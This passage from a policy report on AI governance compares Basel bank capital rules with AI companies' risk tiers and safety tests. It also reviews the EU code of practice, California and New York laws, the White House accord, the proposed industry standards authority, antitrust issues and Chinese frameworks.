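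The differences could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although the effect was less than one point for 22 of the banks. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. AI companies could similarly agree that one model is more dangerous than another but still put the same model in different tiers, because tiers depend on the level of risk, not just the ranking.

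In December the Basel Committee published a similar study of trading risks. Seventeen banks calculated the capital they would need for identical portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the results was between 24% and 30% of the average. For one common type of model, the researchers then removed the differences in three technical choices, such as how many years of data the banks used, and the variation fell by only about a third. An AI standard that fixed only the token budget and the number of trials might similarly leave most of the variation between companies' results.

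Banks also had an incentive to produce low estimates, since a lower estimate meant they needed less capital. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) describes the eventual response, an "output floor" that stops a bank's own models from bringing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 million and the bank's models give $60 million, the bank has to use $72.5 million. A better model can still lower the bank's total, but by no more than 27.5%. The committee also banned internal models for some purposes, including estimating losses from misconduct and failed internal processes, which are hard to predict.

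The figure of 72.5% was a compromise, not a number derived from a theory of risk. According to American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital ‘floor’ for remaining Basel rules*, the committee's chairman, Stefan Ingves, explained that some members had wanted a higher floor and others a lower one. A rough compromise can still be useful if everyone applies it in the same way.

US regulators proposed in March 2026 to go further and stop letting the largest banks calculate risk weights with their own models. According to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, the same package would reduce the highest-quality capital these banks must hold by up to about 4.8%. AI companies that fear a common method therefore need not assume that it will bring a stricter limit.

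### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks have records of many thousands of loans. If a bank estimates that 1% of a group of borrowers will default each year, it can check the estimate against the number who do. AI companies can't check their estimates of catastrophic risk this way. The Basel Committee's July study found the largest differences in ratings of governments, which rarely default, and suggested that a lack of data was partly responsible. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk will probably differ even more.

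Differences of that size would make a floor like Basel's hard to use. Suppose the standard method estimates that the hospital-hacking model adds $20 million of harm a year, the company's own method gives $4 million, and the limit is $10 million. With a 72.5% floor, the company would have to report $14.5 million and could not release the model, even if its own estimate were more accurate. Since two groups of experts can differ tenfold about the same scenario, the standard method's estimate would determine the outcome in nearly every case, and that estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten.

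AI also has no standard method to base a floor on. One floor in the December study relied on the banks' own models, and it varied even more between banks than the estimates it was supposed to limit. A floor based on AI companies' own estimates would probably do no better.

Capital is also more flexible than AI safeguards. A bank can use the same dollar to cover a bad mortgage or a trading loss, but a filter for questions about viruses doesn't stop someone from stealing the model's weights. A regulator therefore can't simply tell an AI company to increase its safeguards by 20%, as it could with a bank's capital.

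The Basel Committee considers some variety in banks' models desirable, because banks that all measured risk the same way might also react the same way and destabilise the markets. This lesson does carry over to AI. If every AI company used the same filter, a single trick could defeat them all. Allowing different methods can therefore make the industry safer as well as more inventive.

AI regulators could also copy the committee's experiment by giving several companies the same downloadable model and the same description of who will use it, then asking each company for a tier and a risk estimate. Comparing the answers would show how much of the difference between companies' ratings comes from their methods, and regulators could do this before anyone agrees on the best method.

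### The European code and formal standards

The EU's code of practice mainly prescribes a process. The final text, from July 2025, requires tiers for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must base these "systemic risk tiers" on capabilities, but may also consider how a model tends to behave, risk estimates, or other suitable measures. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers don't fit. Either way, they must explain why their criteria keep the risk acceptable.

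The code doesn't specify how many tiers a company should have, where the boundaries should be or which tests to use. Like Anthropic's policy, it calls for a justification rather than a particular safeguard, though under the code a regulator can question that justification.

The code is more prescriptive about security. It lists specific measures, but a company may replace one of them with another that achieves the same objective. The code also encourages innovation more generally. Under its introductory principles, if a company shows that it can achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, others should recognise this as an advance and consider adopting it. The code doesn't explain how to prove that two methods are equally safe.

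Formal standards from other industries could help with that kind of problem. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, a general standard, and ISO 14971, for medical devices. Four of the memo's contributors also worked on the earlier Oxford memo on risk tiers.

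They found that formal standards are better than the companies' frameworks at getting organisations to explain their decisions. Under the standards, an organisation must justify its limits, connect its test results to the likelihood and severity of harm, and check that its safeguards work. The companies' frameworks often lacked such explanations, although the companies may have recorded them internally. It was unclear whether tiers with the same name meant the same level of risk, even within one company's framework.

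The companies' frameworks were better suited to fast-changing models than general risk standards were. Microsoft, for example, first looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs deeper tests only if it finds them. The general standards rarely include such triggers. Some frameworks also provide for outsiders to stress-test the company's safeguards, which the standards seldom mention.

Some formal standards are rigorous without dictating a method. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can reuse the risk analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically assessing how the differences between the two devices could create hazards. An AI company could reuse an older model's assessment on the same terms. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of standards on safety, puts safe design first, then guards, then information for users. For the hospital-hacking model, the company might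 first try to train it without the dangerous skill, then rely on a filter, and only then on a usage policy. It could still decide how to do each of these.

Formal standards have their own problems, including inconsistent definitions of risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while ISO 14971 defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Standards also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three. Because Ziosi and colleagues compared documents, their work can't show which approach prevents more harm, but it makes a good case for requiring companies to give reasons for their tiers. Companies could do this without changing any of their tests.

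### Common rules with room for experiments

A floor, such as a shared trigger of one completed attack on AISI's practice network, is the simplest way to combine common rules with some freedom. Companies can be more cautious than the floor requires, but a company that has found a better way to show that its model is safe cannot use that method instead.

A standard could also require each company to report results from a common test alongside those from its own. The largest American banks similarly calculate their capital requirements with both the standard method and their own models, and must follow the stricter result. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* reports that the March 2026 proposals would replace this with a single calculation for each bank.

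Always using the stricter result would be cautious, but it would discourage companies from looking hard for dangerous abilities, because a more demanding test could raise a model's tier but never lower it. A smaller safety buffer for better tests would give companies a reason to develop them. Suppose the higher tier starts at a 40% success rate, and the buffer for the common test is 10 percentage points. A model that scores 32% counts as 42% and goes into the higher tier. The company then runs its own test with better tools and a larger token budget, and the model scores 36%. If the company can show that further improvements would add no more than 3 points, the model counts as 39% and stays in the lower tier. Outsiders could still compare companies by their results on the common test.

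An equivalence clause lets a company replace a required safeguard with one that protects at least as well, so the standard has to define "at least as well". Suppose the required filter blocks 900 of 1,000 test attacks and a new monitoring system blocks 905. With this many trials, the new system could still be about two percentage points worse. The company can switch if the standard tolerates a gap of three points, but it needs many more trials if the standard tolerates only one.

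The test attacks would also have to be new, because attackers who have learned to beat a filter may fail against an unfamiliar monitor at first and then adapt. In a sensible trial, the company would keep the old filter running, record what the monitor would have caught, and pay experts to attack the monitor alone. If that went well, the company could drop the filter for vetted users first and then for everyone.

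Expiry dates would keep a standard from relying on tests that are no longer informative. Two models solved AISI's Zero Energy network during the year it was expected to remain unsolved. At that speed, the five-year reviews of ISO standards would be far too slow. A standard could require a review of each test after a year, or as soon as the best model scores above 80%. If the review ran late, the old test would have to stay in force, because otherwise a company could escape the requirement by delaying the replacement test.

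Lighter duties for smaller firms are common in banking. Most banks worldwide use the regulators' standard method and need no models of their own, and the American proposals would let smaller banks choose whether to adopt the more detailed rules written for the largest banks. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller AI developers unnecessary work, and would let a developer cover a broad category of models with a single analysis.

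A small AI company can create a large risk. Ten people could take a capable downloadable model, train it further on hacking and release the result. It would make more sense to reduce the paperwork for small companies than to raise the threshold for them. A small company whose model reached the shared trigger could install a prescribed set of safeguards and skip the risk modelling. A larger company could choose its own safeguards if it could show that they worked. The small company would have less freedom but would not need a team of risk analysts.

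### Deciding too early or too late

A standard that adopts a poor measure too early directs money and attention towards it. If a law had adopted Anthropic's original three-month testing interval, companies might still be running hurried tests to comply. Anthropic could drop the rule as soon as its board agreed, but legislators usually need much longer to change a law. By then, companies may have built their procedures around the measure and have reasons to defend it.

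Waiting can do similar harm, because the freedom to use different methods is also hard to take back. Banks began using their own models under Basel II around 2008. The Basel Committee published evidence of the inconsistencies in 2013 and agreed on the output floor in 2017. It planned to phase in the floor between 2022 and 2027, but later postponed this. In 2026, American regulators were on their second attempt to implement the 2017 reforms. If fixing an AI standard took as long, flaws found in 2027 might remain until 2040.

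The harm a mistake does depends on what the standard specifies. A poor test does fairly little harm if companies only have to run it and report the results. Fifty attempts at AISI's practice attack would cost about $12,000, and companies could drop the test once a better one was available. A poor mandatory safeguard does much more harm, since every company has to build it and every customer has to put up with it. A poor limit could keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one through.

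Missing measurements, on the other hand, can be impossible to recover. If companies don't run a common test in 2026, a regulator in 2028 may be unable to find out how much more dangerous their models have become, because some of the old models will no longer be available to test.

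## Who could set and enforce common tiers?

A common test is useful only if somebody can make companies run it and report the results. Common tiers involve three separate jobs, and today the companies do most of this work themselves. For the model that can break into hospital networks, somebody has to decide how much added harm is acceptable, such as $10 million a year. Somebody has to write a test that shows whether the model is likely to exceed that limit, and somebody has to check that the company ran the test properly and installed the required safeguards.

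### Who should do which job?

The main reason to leave the limit to governments and the public is that they bear the risk. The company earns money from the model, while patients lose their operations. Knowing how to train a model doesn't help an engineer decide how many lost operations society should accept. Caputo and colleagues take this view, and OpenAI accepts something close to it. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) analyses in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. That week its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise".

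However, a government may not want to set limits. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If elected officials set no limit, each company's own limit applies. That is a good reason for companies to publish their limits, but it doesn't mean they should be the ones to choose them.

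Companies have a better claim to writing the tests because they have the models, the computing power and many of the specialists. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued in July that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract the best people and test on a large scale. The US government already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt CAISI has enough expertise or money.

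Britain's experience suggests that the problem is funding rather than government. AISI, a public body, built The Last Ones and Zero Energy, which provide some of the best public evidence about models' hacking skill. Governments also know more about attackers than companies do, and they have less to gain from a particular result, whereas a company whose model is close to a trigger would benefit from a test that the model fails. It would therefore make sense for companies to propose tests and for a public body to choose among them.

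Technical choices can also hide decisions about risk. If a single completed attack triggers a tier, whoever picks the number of trials decides how often a dangerous model passes the test undetected. A government could keep control of that decision by stating the error it will tolerate, for example by requiring the test to catch a model with a 5% success rate at least 90% of the time. Experts could then calculate the number of trials without deciding what society should tolerate. The chance of missing such a model in *n* independent trials is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 10% at *n* = 45.

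Checking compliance requires access to a company's records and staff, and a willingness to report bad news. An auditor chosen and paid by the company may lose next year's contract for reporting a serious failure. A regulator could reduce that pressure by licensing auditors or assigning them to companies.

The main laws and plans divided the work as follows in early December 2026:

| Arrangement | Status | Who sets the limit | Who checks | Penalties |
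|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Each company | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Each company | New office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | Each company, which must justify it | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
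| White House accord | Voluntary | Each company | Auditors hired by the company, and its board | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Undecided | Probably accredited auditors | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Each company, in the July version | Independent verification organisations | Depend on the final text |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that developers have to describe how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how they incorporate national, international and industry standards. The law allows several tiers of threshold but doesn't specify any. If a common standard existed, developers would have to explain what use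 they made of it, but they could still choose different thresholds.

The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also makes strict promises riskier than lax ones. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that breaks into the practice network on at least 20% of attempts, and another sets its limit at 60%. If both release a model that succeeds on 40% of attempts, only the company with the stricter limit breaks the law. It could have avoided this by raising its limit beforehand and publishing a justification. Publishing the limits at least lets outsiders compare them, which may embarrass the second company.

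New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than California's law and moved towards it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must review it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final version doesn't require outside audits but still requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

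New York also created an office that can write rules, and large developers will pay for it through assessments, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mostly concern transparency, reporting and disclosure, so if the office tried to set a limit on risk, it would probably face a legal challenge. A rule about how companies report their results might be easier to defend. If every company had to state its baseline year, token budget and number of trials, readers could at least tell which results were comparable.

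The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on its view that federal rules already override some state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override them.

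### The European Commission

The European Commission has powers over the most capable models that no other authority matches. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the provider to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the provider to withdraw it. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, whereas a single $1 million penalty in California would be negligible.

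The Commission enforces each company's duty to manage its risks, not a common limit. The code of practice lets companies set the boundaries of their own tiers, but the Commission can challenge their reasons. It can also see unpublished evidence from several companies. Suppose four companies each withheld a model that succeeded in 20% of attempts to hack a hospital, and a fifth released one that succeeded in 60%. The Commission could ask the fifth to explain the difference. If it rejected that explanation, and later rejected similar ones, a common limit might emerge case by case. Other companies could learn from these decisions only if the Commission published its reasoning.

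Revising the code would be more direct. Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office is to encourage updates to the code as standards emerge, so a future version could require a common test or fixed reporting conditions. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Although there are good reasons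 to keep the details of an attack test secret, companies can't prepare for rules they can't read, and the public can't tell whether the government treats all companies alike.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the Seoul commitments in 2024, are not among them. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control:

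- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

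Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

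The White House statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, calls for "minimum internal standards". Each company can therefore write its own minimum, and a favourable audit report will show only that the company met it. As in California, a company with lax standards will pass more easily.

The accord could still lead to more comparable audits. The companies promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and they could begin by having every auditor run one common test and report the result in the same format. If several companies hired the same auditor, it would soon notice whose controls were weakest, although confidentiality might keep it from saying so publicly. The accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders have resisted other plans for common oversight.

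### A standards authority run by the industry

In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies wanted to create a standards body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had already confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body.

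李's summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four main tasks for the authority. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing safety commitments. The last task comes closest to setting common tiers. The three companies, which know best where their definitions differ, could use it to choose a single baseline year for biological risk or to agree on what "Critical" means.

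The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to add to CAISI's tests, and the division of work between the two bodies was unsettled.

The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. It has power because most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

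The planned AI body has no equivalent of the SEC. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

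It is also unclear what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. If membership is voluntary, a company that expects an unfavourable ruling can leave. Customers, insurers or governments could discourage companies from leaving by insisting on SAFA's approval. For example, a hospital group might buy AI services only from members, but this would not stop a gang from using a non-member's model.

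Meta's position is that each company should take responsibility for its own products, without a private or public body over it, according to ETV Bharat. This works reasonably well for harms to a company's own customers, who can complain or go elsewhere, but badly when a customer uses the product to steal a hospital's records. Huang disputes the danger itself, calling predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reported. But a standard for hacking skill does not depend on such predictions, because AISI has already measured models breaking into practice networks.

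Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. The reported plan gives some grounds for concern. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round. They might later have to follow rules they had no say in.

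A rule can shut out these developers without mentioning them. If SAFA required every company to monitor the accounts of people who use a High model, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but one that releases the weights couldn't, because it can't see who uses them. Keeping the weights off the internet may be the right result for a model that can break into hospitals. But if "High" also covers much weaker models, the rule removes a competitor without making anyone safer. SAFA could reduce the suspicion by publishing the evidence for each boundary and giving votes to open-weight developers and likely victims such as hospitals.

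Finding independent experts will be difficult in such a small field. Paul Christiano, who is under consideration as a scientific adviser, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, according to 李. Beth Barnes, who is also under consideration, runs METR, which already reviews AI companies' risk reports. Both have relevant expertise, but SAFA would need strict rules about whether people may take part in decisions that affect an organisation they work with.

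### Competition law

Competing companies have to be careful about what they agree to. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept technical standards that have real benefits, as long as competitors don't use the process to exclude a rival.

The US Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Manufacturers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic conduit, which a private fire safety association was about to allow in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which narrowly failed. Many state and local governments routinely adopted the code, so the vote kept plastic conduit out of many buildings. The manufacturers argued that they were trying to influence legislation, but the court held that this did not protect them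 from antitrust liability. Three AI companies that voted to classify every downloadable model as unacceptable could face a similar claim.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. An agreement to use the same practice network is unlikely to cause much trouble, because each company still decides what to sell. An agreement that nobody will release a model above a certain score looks more like an agreement to restrict supply, even if the motive is safety. This is another reason for a government to set the limit. FINRA's rules get some protection from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them, but SAFA would not have that protection.

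European competition law is similarly more favourable to standards if anyone can take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent and adoption is voluntary. This creates a dilemma for SAFA, because a voluntary standard is legally safer but less useful. In the United States, the companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement.

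### Bills in Congress

Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by giving a standards body legal authority. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would have partly done this. It would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, and CAISI would have received $300 million over three years. But companies would still have written the safety plans that the auditors checked.

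The draft would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then split it into 11 bills. In July they introduced a separate safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Saxena (2026) describes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill sets duties according to what a system can do and requires reviews by independent verification organisations.

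Trahan is now rewriting this bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, when any bill that hasn't passed will have to start again. The new version would set a federal minimum and let states keep more protective rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its full text is not yet public.

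It can be hard to tell which of two rules is more protective. Suppose federal law triggers safeguards if a model completes the practice attack at least once in 20 trials, and a state law triggers them if the model completes it at least twice in 50.

| Model's true success rate | Chance that the federal rule catches it | Chance that the state rule catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 9% |
| 5% | 64% | 72% |

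The state's rule is better than the federal rule at catching the more capable model but worse at catching the weaker one, so a court could not say which rule was more protective without knowing which models the law was meant to catch. Congress could avoid this problem by stating the error rate it will tolerate, or by letting states add tests but not replace the federal test.

### Formal standards bodies

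ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and auditors can certify companies against it. ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, gives guidance on managing AI risks. Both could help an auditor check whether a company follows an orderly process, but neither sets tiers for models. A certified company could therefore still release a model that its competitors would withhold.

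In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC also have a joint AI committee. It works mainly on technical standards for the AI Act's high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and has missed its original deadlines. Its work could eventually matter for the most capable models too. Under the Act, companies can rely on the code of practice until a European harmonised standard is available, and a company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A harmonised standard with common tests would therefore carry much more weight than one from SAFA, without requiring a new law.

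These organisations work by consensus among many national delegations, which makes it harder for three companies to dominate them. Company employees still do much of the drafting, because few others have the time and the expertise. Consensus is also too slow for picking individual tests. A committee could instead define terms, specify how to report a success rate and write a standard for choosing and retiring tests. A faster body such as AISI could then pick the tests.

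### Could tiers match across borders?

Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of the most capable AI on 22 September 2026, and that Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards the next day. In November, Australia announced plans for mandatory safety rules and a new regulator. Companies would have to allow independent evaluations and respond to updated standards, but the government has not yet said which models the rules will cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

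Common tiers would cover the best open-weight models only if China took part. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, grades risk by a system's capability, where people use it and how widely they use it, so the hospital-hacking model could receive a low grade if a few security firms used it and a much higher one if millions of people did. OpenAI's High threshold depends on capability alone, so the model would be rated High in both cases. A table of equivalents could not convert one grade into the other without information about the users.

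A second Chinese document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, is easier to compare. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published it in July 2025. For each risk, it sets a yellow line, which gives early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable outcome. Models below the yellow line are suitable for routine use, those between the lines need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and development or deployment should halt for those past the red line. Like OpenAI's Critical threshold, the red line can stop development, and the yellow line serves much the same purpose as Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels.

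In the first test results, from the laboratory's 2025 assessment, no model crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI has no threshold for manipulation, so a model rated yellow for it in Shanghai would have no corresponding rating at OpenAI. The Chinese framework also considers the attacker and the setting, not only the model's ability, which makes its colours hard to match to OpenAI's labels.

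Rating the same downloadable model under both countries' frameworks would show where the frameworks differ, just as it would for companies. If laboratories in London and Shanghai measured different success rates, they would need to fix the test. If only the tiers differed, the disagreement would be about definitions or acceptable risk.

Governments would probably be reluctant to share their most realistic tests, since an adversary could learn what to attack from a practice network that resembles a real power grid. They could begin with tests based on known software flaws, or ask an institute in a third country to hold the test and report only the scores. Biological tests would be harder to share, because even a list of the questions could reveal which steps matter most.

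Countries that use the same tests might still choose different limits, as France and the United States do for nuclear reactors. France's stricter limit works because it applies to the reactors that could harm people nearby. A strict French limit on AI would do much less to protect French hospitals from hacking, because a gang could download an equally capable model that another country had allowed a company to release.
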